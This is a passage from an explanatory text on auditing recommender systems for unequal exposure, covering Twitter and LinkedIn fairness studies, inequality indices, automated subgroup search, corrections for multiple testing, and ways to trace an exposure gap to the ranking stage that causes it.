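Twitter, now X, did not know its users' race, so its researchers checked the home timeline for racial bias by comparing counties. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) covered tens of millions of US users who had tweeted between September 1 and 9, 2021. The researchers assigned each user to the county they had logged in from most often during two weeks in August, and took each county's racial composition from census data.

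They counted an impression only when at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second, and counted each reader once. People who tweet more or have more followers naturally get more impressions, so they calculated

normalised impressions = unique impressions ÷ ((1 + tweets) × (1 + followers))

They called a user "amplified" if this figure was above the US median. Then they fitted a straight line to see whether the share of amplified users in a county rose or fell with the Black or White share of its population. They did this twice, once giving more weight to counties with more Twitter users and once treating all counties equally:

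| Population | Slope, weighted by users | 95% interval | Slope, counties equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | 0.032 to 0.073 | +0.059 |
| White | −0.145 | −0.161 to −0.129 | −0.066 |

In the weighted version, a county whose White share was 10 percentage points higher had about 1.5 points fewer amplified users. A county whose Black share was 10 points higher had about 0.5 points more. The result for the Black share is significant by the usual standard because its interval excludes zero, although the paper's text describes it as not significant. It is very small, since the Black share explains less than 1% of the variation between counties.

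The audit found no sign that tweets from counties with larger White populations got more than their share of exposure. It can't show whether Black authors got less exposure than White authors, because the amplified users in a mostly Black county with many of them could all be White. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not separate race from whether a county was urban or rural.

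The metric also divides impressions by followers, so an author with 500 followers and 50 impressions gets about the same score as one with 5,000 followers and 500 impressions. If Twitter's recommendations had previously left Black authors with fewer followers, the metric would hide that loss. X has since replaced much of its ranking system, so the results describe the older one. The method is still useful where a company knows only roughly where people live, but mainly for deciding what to investigate next.

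#### LinkedIn's estimates for individuals

LinkedIn's newer system estimates the probability that each US member belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups. It combines surname with postal area, using 2010 census tables. For group r, surname s and area g, the probability is

P(r given s and g) = P(r given s) × P(g given r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

In an example with only two groups, A and B, 30% of people with a certain surname belong to A and 70% to B. A particular area is home to 1% of A's members and 0.2% of B's. Multiplying these shares gives 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0030 for A and 0.70 × 0.002 = 0.0014 for B. Someone with this surname in this area therefore has a 0.0030 ÷ (0.0030 + 0.0014) ≈ 68% probability of belonging to A. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is probably not quite true.

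This person would count as 0.68 of a member of A and 0.32 of a member of B when LinkedIn calculates each group's average, because it doesn't assign anyone to a single group.

When group membership is uncertain, measured gaps look smaller than the real ones. Suppose the quality of recommendations averages 0.40 for group A and 0.50 for group B. Half of the members each have an 80% probability of belonging to A, the other half have a 20% probability, and both figures are accurate. The probability-weighted averages are 0.432 for A and 0.468 for B, so the measured gap is 0.036, little more than a third of the true gap of 0.10. Because of this effect, which Osoba and colleagues warn about, a small measured gap is weak evidence that the real gap is small.

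Privacy was the other difficulty, since a table of everyone's probable race would be dangerous if it leaked. LinkedIn's responsible AI team has the race estimates, and its product team has the figures on how the recommender system treated each member. Encryption lets the responsible AI team combine the product team's figures without reading them, and the product team then decrypts only the results for whole groups. LinkedIn also changes about 5% of the self-reported answers at random before using them, so that nobody can be sure what a member answered, and it deletes the individual data after each run.

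Nobody can inspect an encrypted calculation to find errors, so LinkedIn tested it on simulated data with known answers. Across 40,000 simulated searches, the results matched the true values to within 0.0003, which is good evidence that the encrypted arithmetic works. The test doesn't show whether the race estimates are accurate, because the researchers generated the race probabilities independently of the outcomes. The protection also meant that testing took at least ten times the resources needed for a comparable system run by one team.

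LinkedIn has reported results for two live systems. In the first, which ranks members, it found no significant evidence in the top six ranks that Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, were ranked too low or too high. In the second, which recommends items to members, the confidence intervals for all six groups overlapped, which LinkedIn counts as low bias.

LinkedIn's present test checks whether intervals overlap, which can miss a real gap. Suppose two groups score 0.50 and 0.53, each with a margin of 0.02. The intervals overlap, but if the estimates are independent, the margin on the difference is about 0.028, so the gap of 0.03 is statistically significant. LinkedIn could resample the difference instead. Vague estimates also make a real gap easier to miss because they shrink the measured gap, and combining three groups into one can hide harm to any one of them.

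The intervals also leave out errors in the race estimates, as Osoba and colleagues acknowledge. In the second system, every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. The researchers think this is because they had to exclude members outside the United States and those in some states with stricter privacy laws. Either way, the people in the test differed from the people the system serves.

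Even so, this is much better than having no data on race, and other companies can copy parts of it. A smaller company could use the weighted averages without the encryption if it has another safe way to handle the data. It would also need good tables linking names and areas to groups, and these are hard to find outside the United States.

### A checklist for judging an ad hoc metric

- Did the team define the group, the loss and the comparison before it saw the results?
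- What is in the denominator, and which harms could that choice hide?
- Does the conclusion hold with another reasonable denominator or position weight?
- Did the team resample whole creators or users, rather than single impressions?
- Does the metric find nothing when the team shuffles the labels, and find a bias that the team has planted?
- If the team estimated personal traits, how large a gap could the errors conceal?

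## Finding harm to groups nobody listed

A team can't calculate an exposure ratio until someone names a group. If nobody can name one, the team can measure how unequal the results are across all users or creators, or have software compare many groups and list those that differ most. Measuring overall inequality requires no personal data, but it can miss a gap between groups. Comparing many groups can find such a gap if the records describe the groups, but it also produces many false alarms.

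### The Atkinson index

The best-documented attempt to detect harm without naming groups comes from LinkedIn. In *Fairness Through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) described how the company measured the effect of product changes on inequality between its members. They worried about groups that no law protects, such as members with few useful contacts, and wondered how many other such groups everyone was overlooking. LinkedIn also had a practical reason not to rely on named groups, since it had no data on many members' ethnicity or religion, as Kahn (2020) reported in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site*.

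The researchers used a measure that the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970 to compare incomes. For n users with values x₁ to xₙ, it is

A = 1 − [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ n]^(1÷(1−ε)) ÷ (mean of x)

The setting ε (epsilon) determines how much inequality matters. At 0 it doesn't matter at all, and the index is always 0. At 0.5 the formula becomes

A = 1 − (mean of √x)² ÷ (mean of x)

Suppose ten users average two sessions (visits) a week. If each has exactly two, the index is 1 − (√2)² ÷ 2 = 0. If two users instead have nine sessions each and the other eight have 0.25, or one every four weeks, the average is still two, so it doesn't show the difference. But the square roots are now 3 and 0.5, and their mean is (2 × 3 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 1, so the index rises to 1 − 1² ÷ 2 = 0.5.

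The index stays the same if everyone's sessions double or halve. A team can therefore compare a week with a month, but it still has to watch the average to notice when everyone's sessions fall.

### Choosing how much inequality matters

LinkedIn's researchers suggest setting ε by asking decision-makers how much total activity they would give up to have it spread more evenly. In their example, a chief executive expects a million sessions a week, with 95% of them from the more active half of users. Engineers can bring that share down to 70%, but the total will fall. The lowest total the executive would accept determines ε. A minimum of 900,000 sessions gives an ε of about 0.22, and a minimum of about 750,000 gives an ε of 0.5.

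The index therefore works as a discount on the total. In the ten-user example, a person with an ε of 0.5 would consider the 20 unequal sessions worth no more than 10 equal ones. Saint-Jacques and colleagues add that such a person would rather give up 1% of sessions than launch a feature that raises the index by 0.01. That holds only when the index is close to 0. At 0.5, the same rise is as bad as losing 2% of sessions.

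No data can show which ε is right, but the choice changes the result. For the same ten users, the index is 0.5 when ε is 0.5 but only 0.24 when ε is 0.22. When ε is 1 or above, a single user with no sessions pushes the index to its maximum, so those settings are useless for a service with inactive users. As with any metric, the team should choose the setting before it sees the results.

### From one experiment to the whole site

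In an A/B test, LinkedIn calculated the index separately for members with the old version and members with the new one, then divided the difference by its standard error to judge whether chance could explain it. The published formula leaves out a square root, so it divides by the variance instead. This may be only a misprint, but it would mislead anyone who copied it. For example, a difference of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.008 gives 1.25, which is not significant, but dividing by the variance gives 156, which would wrongly appear highly significant.

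The researchers checked their variance formula by resampling real LinkedIn data, and the two methods usually agreed to within 4%. A company with different data should repeat this check and also compare random groups that have the same version, as in the Facebook tests. *Beyond Normality* (2025) cites work in which up to 30% of such comparisons gave a false alarm, and names skewed metrics as one cause. Sessions and impressions are usually very skewed.

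A feature can make the people in a test more equal while making the whole site less equal. Suppose eight members outside the test have one session each, and two members inside it have four and nine. The feature raises the member with four sessions to nine. With an ε of 0.5, the Atkinson index inside the test falls from 0.04 to 0. Across all ten members it rises from 0.20 to 0.25, because the gap between that member and the other eight has grown.

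LinkedIn therefore also estimated a site-wide effect. It scaled up the results for each version as if every member in the target segment had that version, added the actual figures for everyone outside the segment, and compared the two resulting site-wide estimates.

Every month, a core team reviewed all the experiments and picked those that had raised or lowered inequality the most. It asked the people who ran them what they had changed and why, then met with them to discuss whether the effect was intended and what to do next. If inequality had risen, the team usually recommended looking for the groups behind the rise, for example by comparing countries, or by comparing members with strong networks to those with weak ones. The team kept a record of each case.

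The review could not block a launch. Product managers had to consider inequality but did not have to reduce it, according to Kahn. For example, LinkedIn might still launch a change that helped influencers but put people with few connections at a disadvantage, after discussing ways to reduce the effect.

### What LinkedIn found

Saint-Jacques and colleagues studied thousands of LinkedIn experiments over more than a year and found that changes with no average effect often still affected some members. In one case, a team promoted a feature and saw no average harm to the rest of the site, but inequality in engagement rose, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the change. Experimenters often had not intended their changes' effects on inequality, whether good or bad.

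Faster and more reliable pages helped the least active members most, perhaps because they had slower phones and connections. Improvements to a version of the app for slow networks also helped these members most. Sending new members one or two notifications in their first week also reduced inequality, since it mainly helped people who might otherwise have left.

Bundling notifications for the most active members also reduced inequality, but mostly by changing outcomes at the top of the distribution. An inequality index can fall because the worst-off gain or because the best-off lose, so a team should check which happened before treating the drop as an improvement.

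The main example is a feature that told job seekers about suitable vacancies within minutes. LinkedIn published these results:

| Outcome | Published change |
|---|---|
| Interactions with jobs | +8.96% |
| Engagement of poorly connected members | +6.72% |
| Engagement of well-connected members | +2.66% |
| Inequality in engagement | Fell |

LinkedIn multiplied the effects by a random number to keep the real ones confidential. The number is always positive, so the published effects have the correct sign, but it is below 0.1 about a quarter of the time and sometimes above 3. The true rise in interactions could therefore be 3% or 90%. Poorly connected members gained about 2.5 times as much as well-connected ones if LinkedIn used the same random number throughout, but that comparison is not valid if it drew a new number for each row.

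The feature also spread applications more evenly across vacancies. The researchers thought that members with weak networks had been less likely to hear about jobs from contacts, and that some people don't apply once they see that others have. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

These lessons are only suggestive, because the paper doesn't say how many of the experiments raised or lowered inequality. They may also be out of date, since LinkedIn has since described a different system for checking experiments, and it is unclear whether the monthly review still takes place.

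### Twitter's comparison of measures

In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues at Twitter (2022) tested several measures of inequality on the company's data from more than 100 million people who had tweeted in August 2021. They compared the Atkinson index with the Gini coefficient, ratios between the top and bottom of the distribution, and the share that goes to the top 1% or 10% of authors.

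The ten users from earlier show how these measures can disagree:

| Sessions per user | Atkinson index (ε = 0.5) | Gini coefficient | Share of the top two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have 2 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Two have 9, eight have 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 90% |
| Two have 9, four have 0.5, four have 0 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 90% |

In the last row, four users have stopped visiting. The top share doesn't change, because it ignores how the remaining 10% is divided. The Atkinson index changes most because it gives extra weight to people with very little.

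On Twitter, the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of every kind of interaction, and the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 for each kind. Ratios worked badly on these data because the bottom 20% of authors had no likes or retweets, so comparing the top with the bottom meant dividing by zero.

Lazovich and colleagues preferred the top share because it differed clearly between kinds of interaction, varied little from sample to sample, and was easy to explain to coworkers. People without training in statistics can understand "the top 1% of authors get 80% of impressions", but not a Gini coefficient of 0.96. The Atkinson index would still be the better choice for a service where the main concern is people at the very bottom.

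The researchers also used the measures to see which parts of Twitter's system concentrated attention most. Impressions from accounts that readers followed were the most evenly spread, while those from recommended accounts they didn't follow were more concentrated. The difference was largest among authors with few followers and nearly disappeared among those with the most. This suggests where to look, but it doesn't prove that the ranking models were at fault. An author with more followers can reach more strangers through those followers, and the researchers could not separate that advantage from the effect of the models.

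#### Later uses

Researchers still use these measures, as Morini and colleagues did in a 2026 simulation. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) was an outside audit of X during the 2024 US election. The researchers ran 120 test accounts and calculated a Gini coefficient for the authors that X recommended to each one. The coefficient averaged more than 0.45 and was highest for right-leaning accounts, so a few authors dominated those accounts' feeds more than they did other feeds.

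That figure does not mean attention on X had become more equal since Twitter measured 0.95, because Ye and colleagues counted only authors who appeared in a test account's feed, while Lazovich and colleagues included authors with no interactions. Ten creators with equal exposure have a Gini coefficient of 0, but adding 90 creators with no exposure raises it to 0.9. A team should therefore use the same rule each time to decide whom to count, or it may mistake a change in the rule for a change in the system.

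Top shares also need care in A/B tests. Analysts often estimate the cut-off for, say, the bottom 75% from their sample and then treat it as exact. Lu, Ding and Zhao (2025), in *Alternative statistical inference for the first normalized incomplete moment*, found that this shortcut made the estimated variance roughly 3 to 12 times too large in simulations, even though it ignores a source of uncertainty. In survey data on American wages, it reduced a test statistic from 2.59 to 1.22, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so a difference between areas no longer appeared significant. Their formula avoids the problem, as does resampling users and recalculating the cut-off each time.

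### When inequality stays the same but a group loses

All these measures ignore who is at the top and who is at the bottom, which is their main limitation. Suppose a service has equal numbers of men and women, and under the old version every man has three sessions a week and every woman has one. The new version reverses these numbers. The Atkinson index, the Gini coefficient and the top share are the same for both versions, although every man has lost two thirds of his sessions.

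Inequality can also fall without helping the disadvantaged group. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six people in two groups. When some richer people give resources to poorer members of their own group, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.21, but the gap between the groups stays the same.

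A small group can lose a lot without much effect on the Atkinson index. If a million users have two sessions each and a new version cuts that to one for 1,000 of them, the index (with ε = 0.5) rises by less than 0.0001. On a real service, ordinary differences between users would hide a change that small.

Whether overall inequality and group gaps tend to move together in practice is a separate question. Ghosh and colleagues studied it with 269 million tweets from about 174,600 Americans whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. For each day of 2021, they calculated overall inequality in likes and retweets, and the gaps between groups defined by age, gender, race or political affiliation. (The abstract refers to impressions, but the study did not have that data.)

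Days with more overall inequality generally had larger average gaps between groups. The rank correlation reached 0.61 for single traits and 0.78 for pairs of traits, such as age and gender. It was weaker for a measure comparing only the best-off and worst-off groups, and close to zero for political affiliation alone. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in modelled networks.

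The Twitter study's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. Viral tweets may explain much of the correlation. If one author's tweet gets a million likes, overall inequality rises that day and so does the average for that author's group. The measure of average gaps also grows when everyone gets more likes, even if the groups' shares don't change. The comparison of best-off and worst-off groups doesn't have that defect, and its correlation was weaker. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

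Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational, and they suggest A/B tests as the next step. Until someone runs those tests, a fall in overall inequality is weak evidence that a particular group is better off. Lazovich and colleagues say that measures of overall inequality should supplement comparisons between groups.

### Searching through groups automatically

LinkedIn later combined checks on named groups with a search for unnamed ones. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes a platform called Every Member, which checked experiments on many metrics and sent alerts about extreme effects. LinkedIn was running hundreds of A/B tests a day, so nobody could study every group in every test by hand.

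To compare two named groups, the platform divided each group's average by the sum of the two averages, then squared the difference between the resulting shares. If men average six job views and women four, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the result is 0.2² = 0.04. If a new version brings the shares to 55% and 45%, the result falls to 0.01. Unlike the Atkinson index, this measure depends on which group each person belongs to. But like the index, it doesn't change if the two groups swap places exactly, because squaring the difference removes its direction.

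For experiments with an alert, LinkedIn could then search for groups that nobody had named, using a method called a causal tree:

1. The software tries dividing the members in many ways, such as active and inactive, or one country and the rest. It picks the division with the strongest evidence that the new version affected the two parts differently.
2. It repeats this inside each part, which produces smaller groups such as inactive members in one country.
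3. It keeps only those divisions where the confidence intervals for the groups' effects don't overlap.
4. It estimates the effects again on data that played no part in the search.

The search often returned no groups at all. The researchers considered this acceptable, because they wanted to act only on differences they could trust.

In 2021, LinkedIn ran a programme of more than 100 experiments to make the site more valuable to members, and kept 2% of members out of all of them for comparison. In late October and early November, job views and page views had risen on average, but an alert showed that men had gained more than women. A search through 15 recorded features, including country, number of connections and recent activity, found that the difference was concentrated among dormant members, who had not used the site recently. Dormant men were visiting more and dormant women less, while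 active men and women had gained about equally.

By January, the gap had shrunk and the confidence intervals overlapped. Later changes to the site may have narrowed the gap, or the first estimate may have been too high, as often happens when a team picks out the most striking result. Friedberg and colleagues say that the pattern could reflect differences in behaviour and does not itself show that LinkedIn was unfair. But the pattern gave the company a much more specific question to investigate than why women gained less.

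Gender was already on LinkedIn's list, so the search found only a new combination of known traits. It could not have found a gap between people with and without a disability unless some recorded feature was a proxy for disability. The alerts also covered only men and women, because LinkedIn lacked data on other genders.

### False alarms

A search that tests 2,000 groups at the 5% level will raise about 100 false alarms even if the system treats every group alike, so the practitioners who complained about thousands of groups had good reason to worry. Rechecking the groups every week adds more comparisons.

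The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 2,000 groups, a result counts only if its p-value is at most 0.000025. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the system treats the groups alike. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5% or less, however much the groups overlap. LinkedIn used it because people who run experiments soon stop trusting a system that often raises false alarms.

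The Bonferroni correction makes the team miss many real biases. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The team sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a limit of k × 0.05 ÷ m. It flags every result up to the last one that falls within its limit. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.30 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the team flags the first three groups. Bonferroni would apply the limit of 0.01 to all five and flag only the first. Pagan and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in their experiment on language models, where they tested many features of posts and authors at once.

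Another option is to search one half of the data and retest the flagged groups on the other half. The table compares these methods when 20 of 2,000 groups really suffer a bias. It assumes that the tests are independent, and that each bias is large enough for a single test on half the data to detect it 80% of the time:

| Method | Affected groups found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, half the data | 16 | 99 |
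| No correction, then a retest on the other half | 13 | 2 or 3 |
| Bonferroni, all the data | 8 | Almost none |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, all the data | 13 | About 1 |

Without a correction or a retest, only 16 of the 115 alarms are real, so an engineer who investigated them in random order would spend most of the time on false alarms.

On these figures, Benjamini–Hochberg is the best choice for most teams. Bonferroni is safer when a false alarm would have serious consequences. It is also safer when the groups overlap in complicated ways, because Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or overlap in fairly simple ways.

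Both corrections also depend on valid p-values. Friedberg and colleagues simulated 1,000 A/B tests, each with a 5% chance of a real difference between groups. Their own measure with a Bonferroni correction gave no false alarms and found 74% of the real differences. When they directly compared the two groups' percentage gains with the same correction, about 81% of the alarms were false. A team should test its search before relying on it, by shuffling the group labels and counting how many alarms remain.

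The team should confirm important findings on fresh data, whichever correction it uses. This protects against mistakes that a correction can't fix, such as trying several metrics and reporting only one. It also gives a more accurate estimate of the gap. Suppose a group's true exposure ratio is 0.95 and the standard error is 0.05. An uncorrected test flags a low ratio only if it is below about 0.90, so if this group is flagged as underexposed, the measured gap is about twice the true gap or larger. The retest doesn't systematically exaggerate the gap. For a bias against creators, the fresh data should come from different creators where possible, because someone who was popular in the first week will probably still be popular in the second.

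### Groups with little data

Corrections for false alarms make small groups even harder to study. The team could test only groups above a minimum size, such as 100 creators, but it would then miss any harm to smaller groups. Combining small groups provides more data but can hide harm to one of them if the others are doing well.

A better compromise is partial pooling, which combines each group's own result with the average for all groups and relies more on the average when the group's data are weak. A simple version is

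pooled estimate = w × group's result + (1 − w) × overall average

where w = t² ÷ (t² + s²). Here s is the standard error of the group's result, and t is how much the groups' true ratios typically differ from the average, measured as a standard deviation. The team estimates t from all the groups together.

Suppose the average exposure ratio is 1, t is 0.1, and two groups both have a measured ratio of 0.5:

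| Group | Standard error | Weight on its own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Small | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The large group almost certainly has a problem. The small group's low ratio may be mostly due to chance, and pooling prevents that ratio alone from putting the group at the top of the list.

But an estimate of 0.95 doesn't show that the small group is fine. It is close to 1 mainly because the team has so little data on the group and the method assumes that the group probably resembles the others. If the group is unusual, pooling will hide the harm the team was looking for. The team should therefore show the original result and its uncertainty beside the pooled estimate. If serious harm is plausible, the team should collect more weeks of data or talk to people in the group.

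### Choosing a method

Measuring inequality suits a company that runs many experiments but knows little about its users' traits. It works best for outcomes where more is clearly better and extreme concentration is a concern, such as job applications or creators' exposure. It isn't obviously good if total time on the app becomes more equal because light users now spend three hours a night on it.

Inequality is also simpler to measure among users than among creators. An A/B test puts each user in one version, so the company can calculate inequality separately for each version. Creators usually appear in both, because viewers in both can see their videos. Lazovich and colleagues planned to study how this overlap affects the choice of measure.

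A search is more suitable when the company has detailed records and suspects that a change affects some groups differently. Unlike an inequality index, it can then identify the people affected. The company can also use both methods, first using the index to pick out unusual experiments and then the search to look for groups within them.

If users have already pointed to a group, the team should test that group directly. Because this is a single test, the team doesn't need to correct for 2,000 other groups, as long as it uses only data collected after the complaint.

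In the video service example, creators with older phones average 60 impressions a day and the others average 110. If exposure were equal within each group, this gap would produce an Atkinson index of only 0.012 with an ε of 0.5. The much larger differences between popular and unpopular creators would probably hide it. A search could find the group easily if its features included the age of each creator's phone. But if the service didn't record creators' phones, neither method would identify the group, and the team would still depend on the creators' complaint.

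## Finding what causes a gap

In the video service example, creators with older phones have an exposure ratio of 0.80, but the team can't tell from that number what causes the gap. These creators may make videos on crowded topics, or viewers may like their videos less. The ranking model may underrate the videos, a later rule may remove them, or the logs may be wrong. A fix for the wrong cause could be useless.

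An outside audit of LinkedIn illustrates how a difference in supply can look like bias in the system. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes how four researchers analysed data from 70 million feed-ranking events without seeing individual records. Technology, finance and law had two to three times the share of posts that US employment figures would predict. The paper presents this as a sign that its method can uncover algorithmic bias, but people in those industries may use LinkedIn more. A comparison with employment figures can't separate that from any effect of the feed.

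### Checking the logs

Logging errors are usually the easiest cause to rule out. Suppose the app records an impression only once a video starts to play, and one group's videos load slowly because they come from older phones. If viewers swipe away before a video starts, the app records no impression, so the group's exposure looks lower than it was. The team can find this error by comparing, for each group, the videos the server sent with those the app reported.

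The team should also look for duplicate records, and for uploads with no phone model that the software counts as "new" by default. No stage should pass on a video it never received. If the gap opened on the day of an app update, the team should investigate that update first. A tester can also watch a known number of videos and check that the logs contain the same number.

An analyst with accurate logs can still reach a wrong conclusion by treating repeated measurements of the same thing as separate observations. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested claims that TikTok hides posts from one side of a dispute. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for almost four weeks. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate observation, the gap in views per follower between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian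 accounts had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared.

Successive readings of one video are not independent, and neither are impressions of one creator's videos. When the researchers randomly shuffled accounts between the two sides, the hourly analysis still showed a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the account-level analysis.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel account, and views don't grow in proportion to followers. Most pro-Palestinian accounts posted in Arabic. The researchers typically found pro-Palestinian videos within an hour of posting, compared with 128 hours for pro-Israel videos.

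The audit doesn't show that TikTok is unbiased. It had only 25 accounts on this topic, so it could rule out only a large difference, roughly one where an account from one side beats an account from the other in three quarters of all pairings. Ibrahim and Girmay add that only the platform's own logs could separate the effect of ranking from audience behaviour.

### Splitting the gap by stage

A company has those logs, so it can follow the group's share of videos through the system:

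| Point in the system | Group's share | Ratio to the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible videos | 15% | |
| Candidates after retrieval | 15% | 1.00 |
| Videos left after ranking | 12.5% | 0.83 |
| Videos shown | 12% | 0.96 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives the exposure ratio, 1.00 × 0.83 × 0.96 ≈ 0.80. Ranking accounts for 2.5 of the 3 percentage points that the group loses, so the team should start there. The group loses the remaining half point between ranking and display, where a filter might reject blurry pictures.

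A loss in retrieval would have been harder to repair. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that a first stage that picks too few of a group's items can make the candidate set "irrecoverably unfair", because the second stage can only choose from that set.

Even so, a retrieval ratio of 1.00 doesn't prove that retrieval works well for the group. Retrieval may pick the right number of older-phone videos but offer them to the wrong viewers. The ranking model would then be right to put those videos low, and the loss would appear at the ranking stage even though retrieval caused it. *From Models to Systems* (2024), which measures retrieval by the quality of the best items found, similarly proves that poor retrieval for one group of users limits what even perfect ranking can do for them.

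Which candidate lists a video appears in can also cause a gap. Suppose the system fills one slot per request at random. A video with one competitor gets the slot half the time, while a video with nine gets it a tenth of the time. If older-phone videos mostly appear in crowded lists, they will get less exposure even without a ranking model. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) shows that exposure can be equal within every list and still be unequal across the whole system.

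The team can find the cause of the loss by shuffling each stored list of candidates and recounting the group's places. If the group gets 15% of the places in the shuffled lists, the model's ordering causes the loss. If it still gets 12.5%, the candidate lists cause it.

The split shows the team where to look but not what went wrong. *Inspire* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search scientific literature, similarly divides losses between finding, selecting and ranking papers. It cautions that finding the cause of a loss requires an intervention, which means changing something and seeing what happens.

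### Changing one input at a time

Suppose the team suspects that picture quality causes the gap. Older phones record less sharply, viewers may abandon blurry videos sooner, and the ranking model favours videos with longer predicted watch times. The team should test separately whether the model ranks blurry videos lower and whether viewers abandon them sooner.

To test whether picture quality affects the model's scores, the team takes 1,000 videos from newer phones and makes a copy of each with an older phone's picture quality. It then runs the originals and the copies through the ranking model for the same stored requests. The creator, sound, caption and click history stay the same, so only the picture can change the score. To test whether picture quality affects viewers, the team shows the originals to some randomly chosen people and the copies to others, and compares how long they watch.

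| Model's score for the blurry copy | Viewers of the blurry copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Leave sooner | The model has learned a real preference |
| Falls | Watch for as long | The model underrates blurry videos |
| Stays the same | Either | Picture quality isn't why the model ranks these videos low |

The sizes of the actual and predicted changes also matter. If viewing time falls by 4% but the model predicts a fall of 15%, viewers do prefer sharp pictures, but the model overestimates how strongly.

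Several inputs may contribute to the gap. Suppose the team replays stored requests with equal picture quality for all videos, and the ranking ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Equalizing click histories instead raises it to 0.90. Changing both inputs together might raise the ratio to 1.00, or only to 0.93 if blurry pictures had already worsened the click histories. The team should therefore test the inputs together as well as separately before deciding how much of the gap each one explains. Click history needs particular care because feedback loops carry the effects of earlier rankings into it.

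The same approach works on live traffic. *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack* (2025) describes A/B tests of a new retrieval score, which estimates how likely a user is to respond to an item once they see it, without mixing in the item's chance of being seen. The system retrieved 25% more distinct items and cut over-recommended popular items by 40%. Because only retrieval changed, the result is good evidence that the old score favoured popular items.

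Outsiders have a harder time holding everything else fixed, as the women who changed their gender setting on LinkedIn found. Some researchers avoid live feeds for this reason. For example, *The Ranking Effect* (2025) used saved screenshots of Reddit's popular page and changed the posts' positions while keeping their content the same.

### Identical posts on Bluesky

Another option is to find posts that are already alike. Bluesky is a social network where anyone can publish a custom feed with its own ranking rules. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, saved the top 50 posts of public feeds about every ten minutes from February to April 2026. They then looked for posts that met these conditions:

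- The text was identical, character for character, but the authors were different.
- The authors had posted within two hours of each other.
- Each post was at most seven days old, and older than the saved list on which the researchers compared them.

This produced 64,853 matched sets from 250 feeds. In 33% of the sets, one copy appeared on the list and another did not. In 6.8%, one copy reached the top ten while another was missing altogether. The words could not explain these differences, so Wang and Singhal looked at the authors and at other features of the posts. They measured exposure as 1 ÷ rank, or zero for a missing post:

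| Trait | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The feed had never listed the author before | Exposure was 0.061 lower, about what a post gets at rank 16 |
| The feed had given the author more exposure before | Exposure was higher, but the result was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests |
| A new author had more followers than an established competitor | The new author still ranked lower in 74% of 746 comparisons |
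| Images, hashtags, replies and other features (304 in all) | None had a significant effect after correction |

The pattern of a penalty for new authors is fairly solid. It remained when the researchers left out any one feed, accounted for which copy came first, or compared only authors who posted within 30 minutes of each other.

The cause is much less certain, because most of the feeds don't publish their rules. A feed might use an author's record directly, which would make it hard for new authors to appear. But a feed that accepts posts only from a list of approved authors would produce the same pattern, and so would one that favours some unmeasured quality of established accounts. Wang and Singhal know that each missing copy was recent enough to appear, but not whether it was ever a candidate for the feed. Some "new" authors may also have appeared on the feed before February.

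Most of the duplicates were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, so original posts may fare differently. The study also didn't compare demographic groups.

The video service could use the same method with better data, since its logs record which videos were candidates. It could find creators who upload from both an old phone and a new one, then compare each creator's videos with one another. This would remove differences in talent and following, though creators may save their best ideas for the phone with the better camera.

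### Withholding the ranking system

Random assignment deals with hidden differences that matching can't remove. When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old one, which listed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared them with a sample of users who had the new timeline, equal to 4% of accounts. For each party, they calculated

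amplification = (share of personalised users who saw its tweets ÷ share of newest-first users who saw them) − 1

If 10% of users with personalised feeds and 5% of the others saw a party's tweets, the party's amplification was 100%. The study measured amplification for 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, the largest mainstream party on the right was amplified more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The difference in Germany was not significant.

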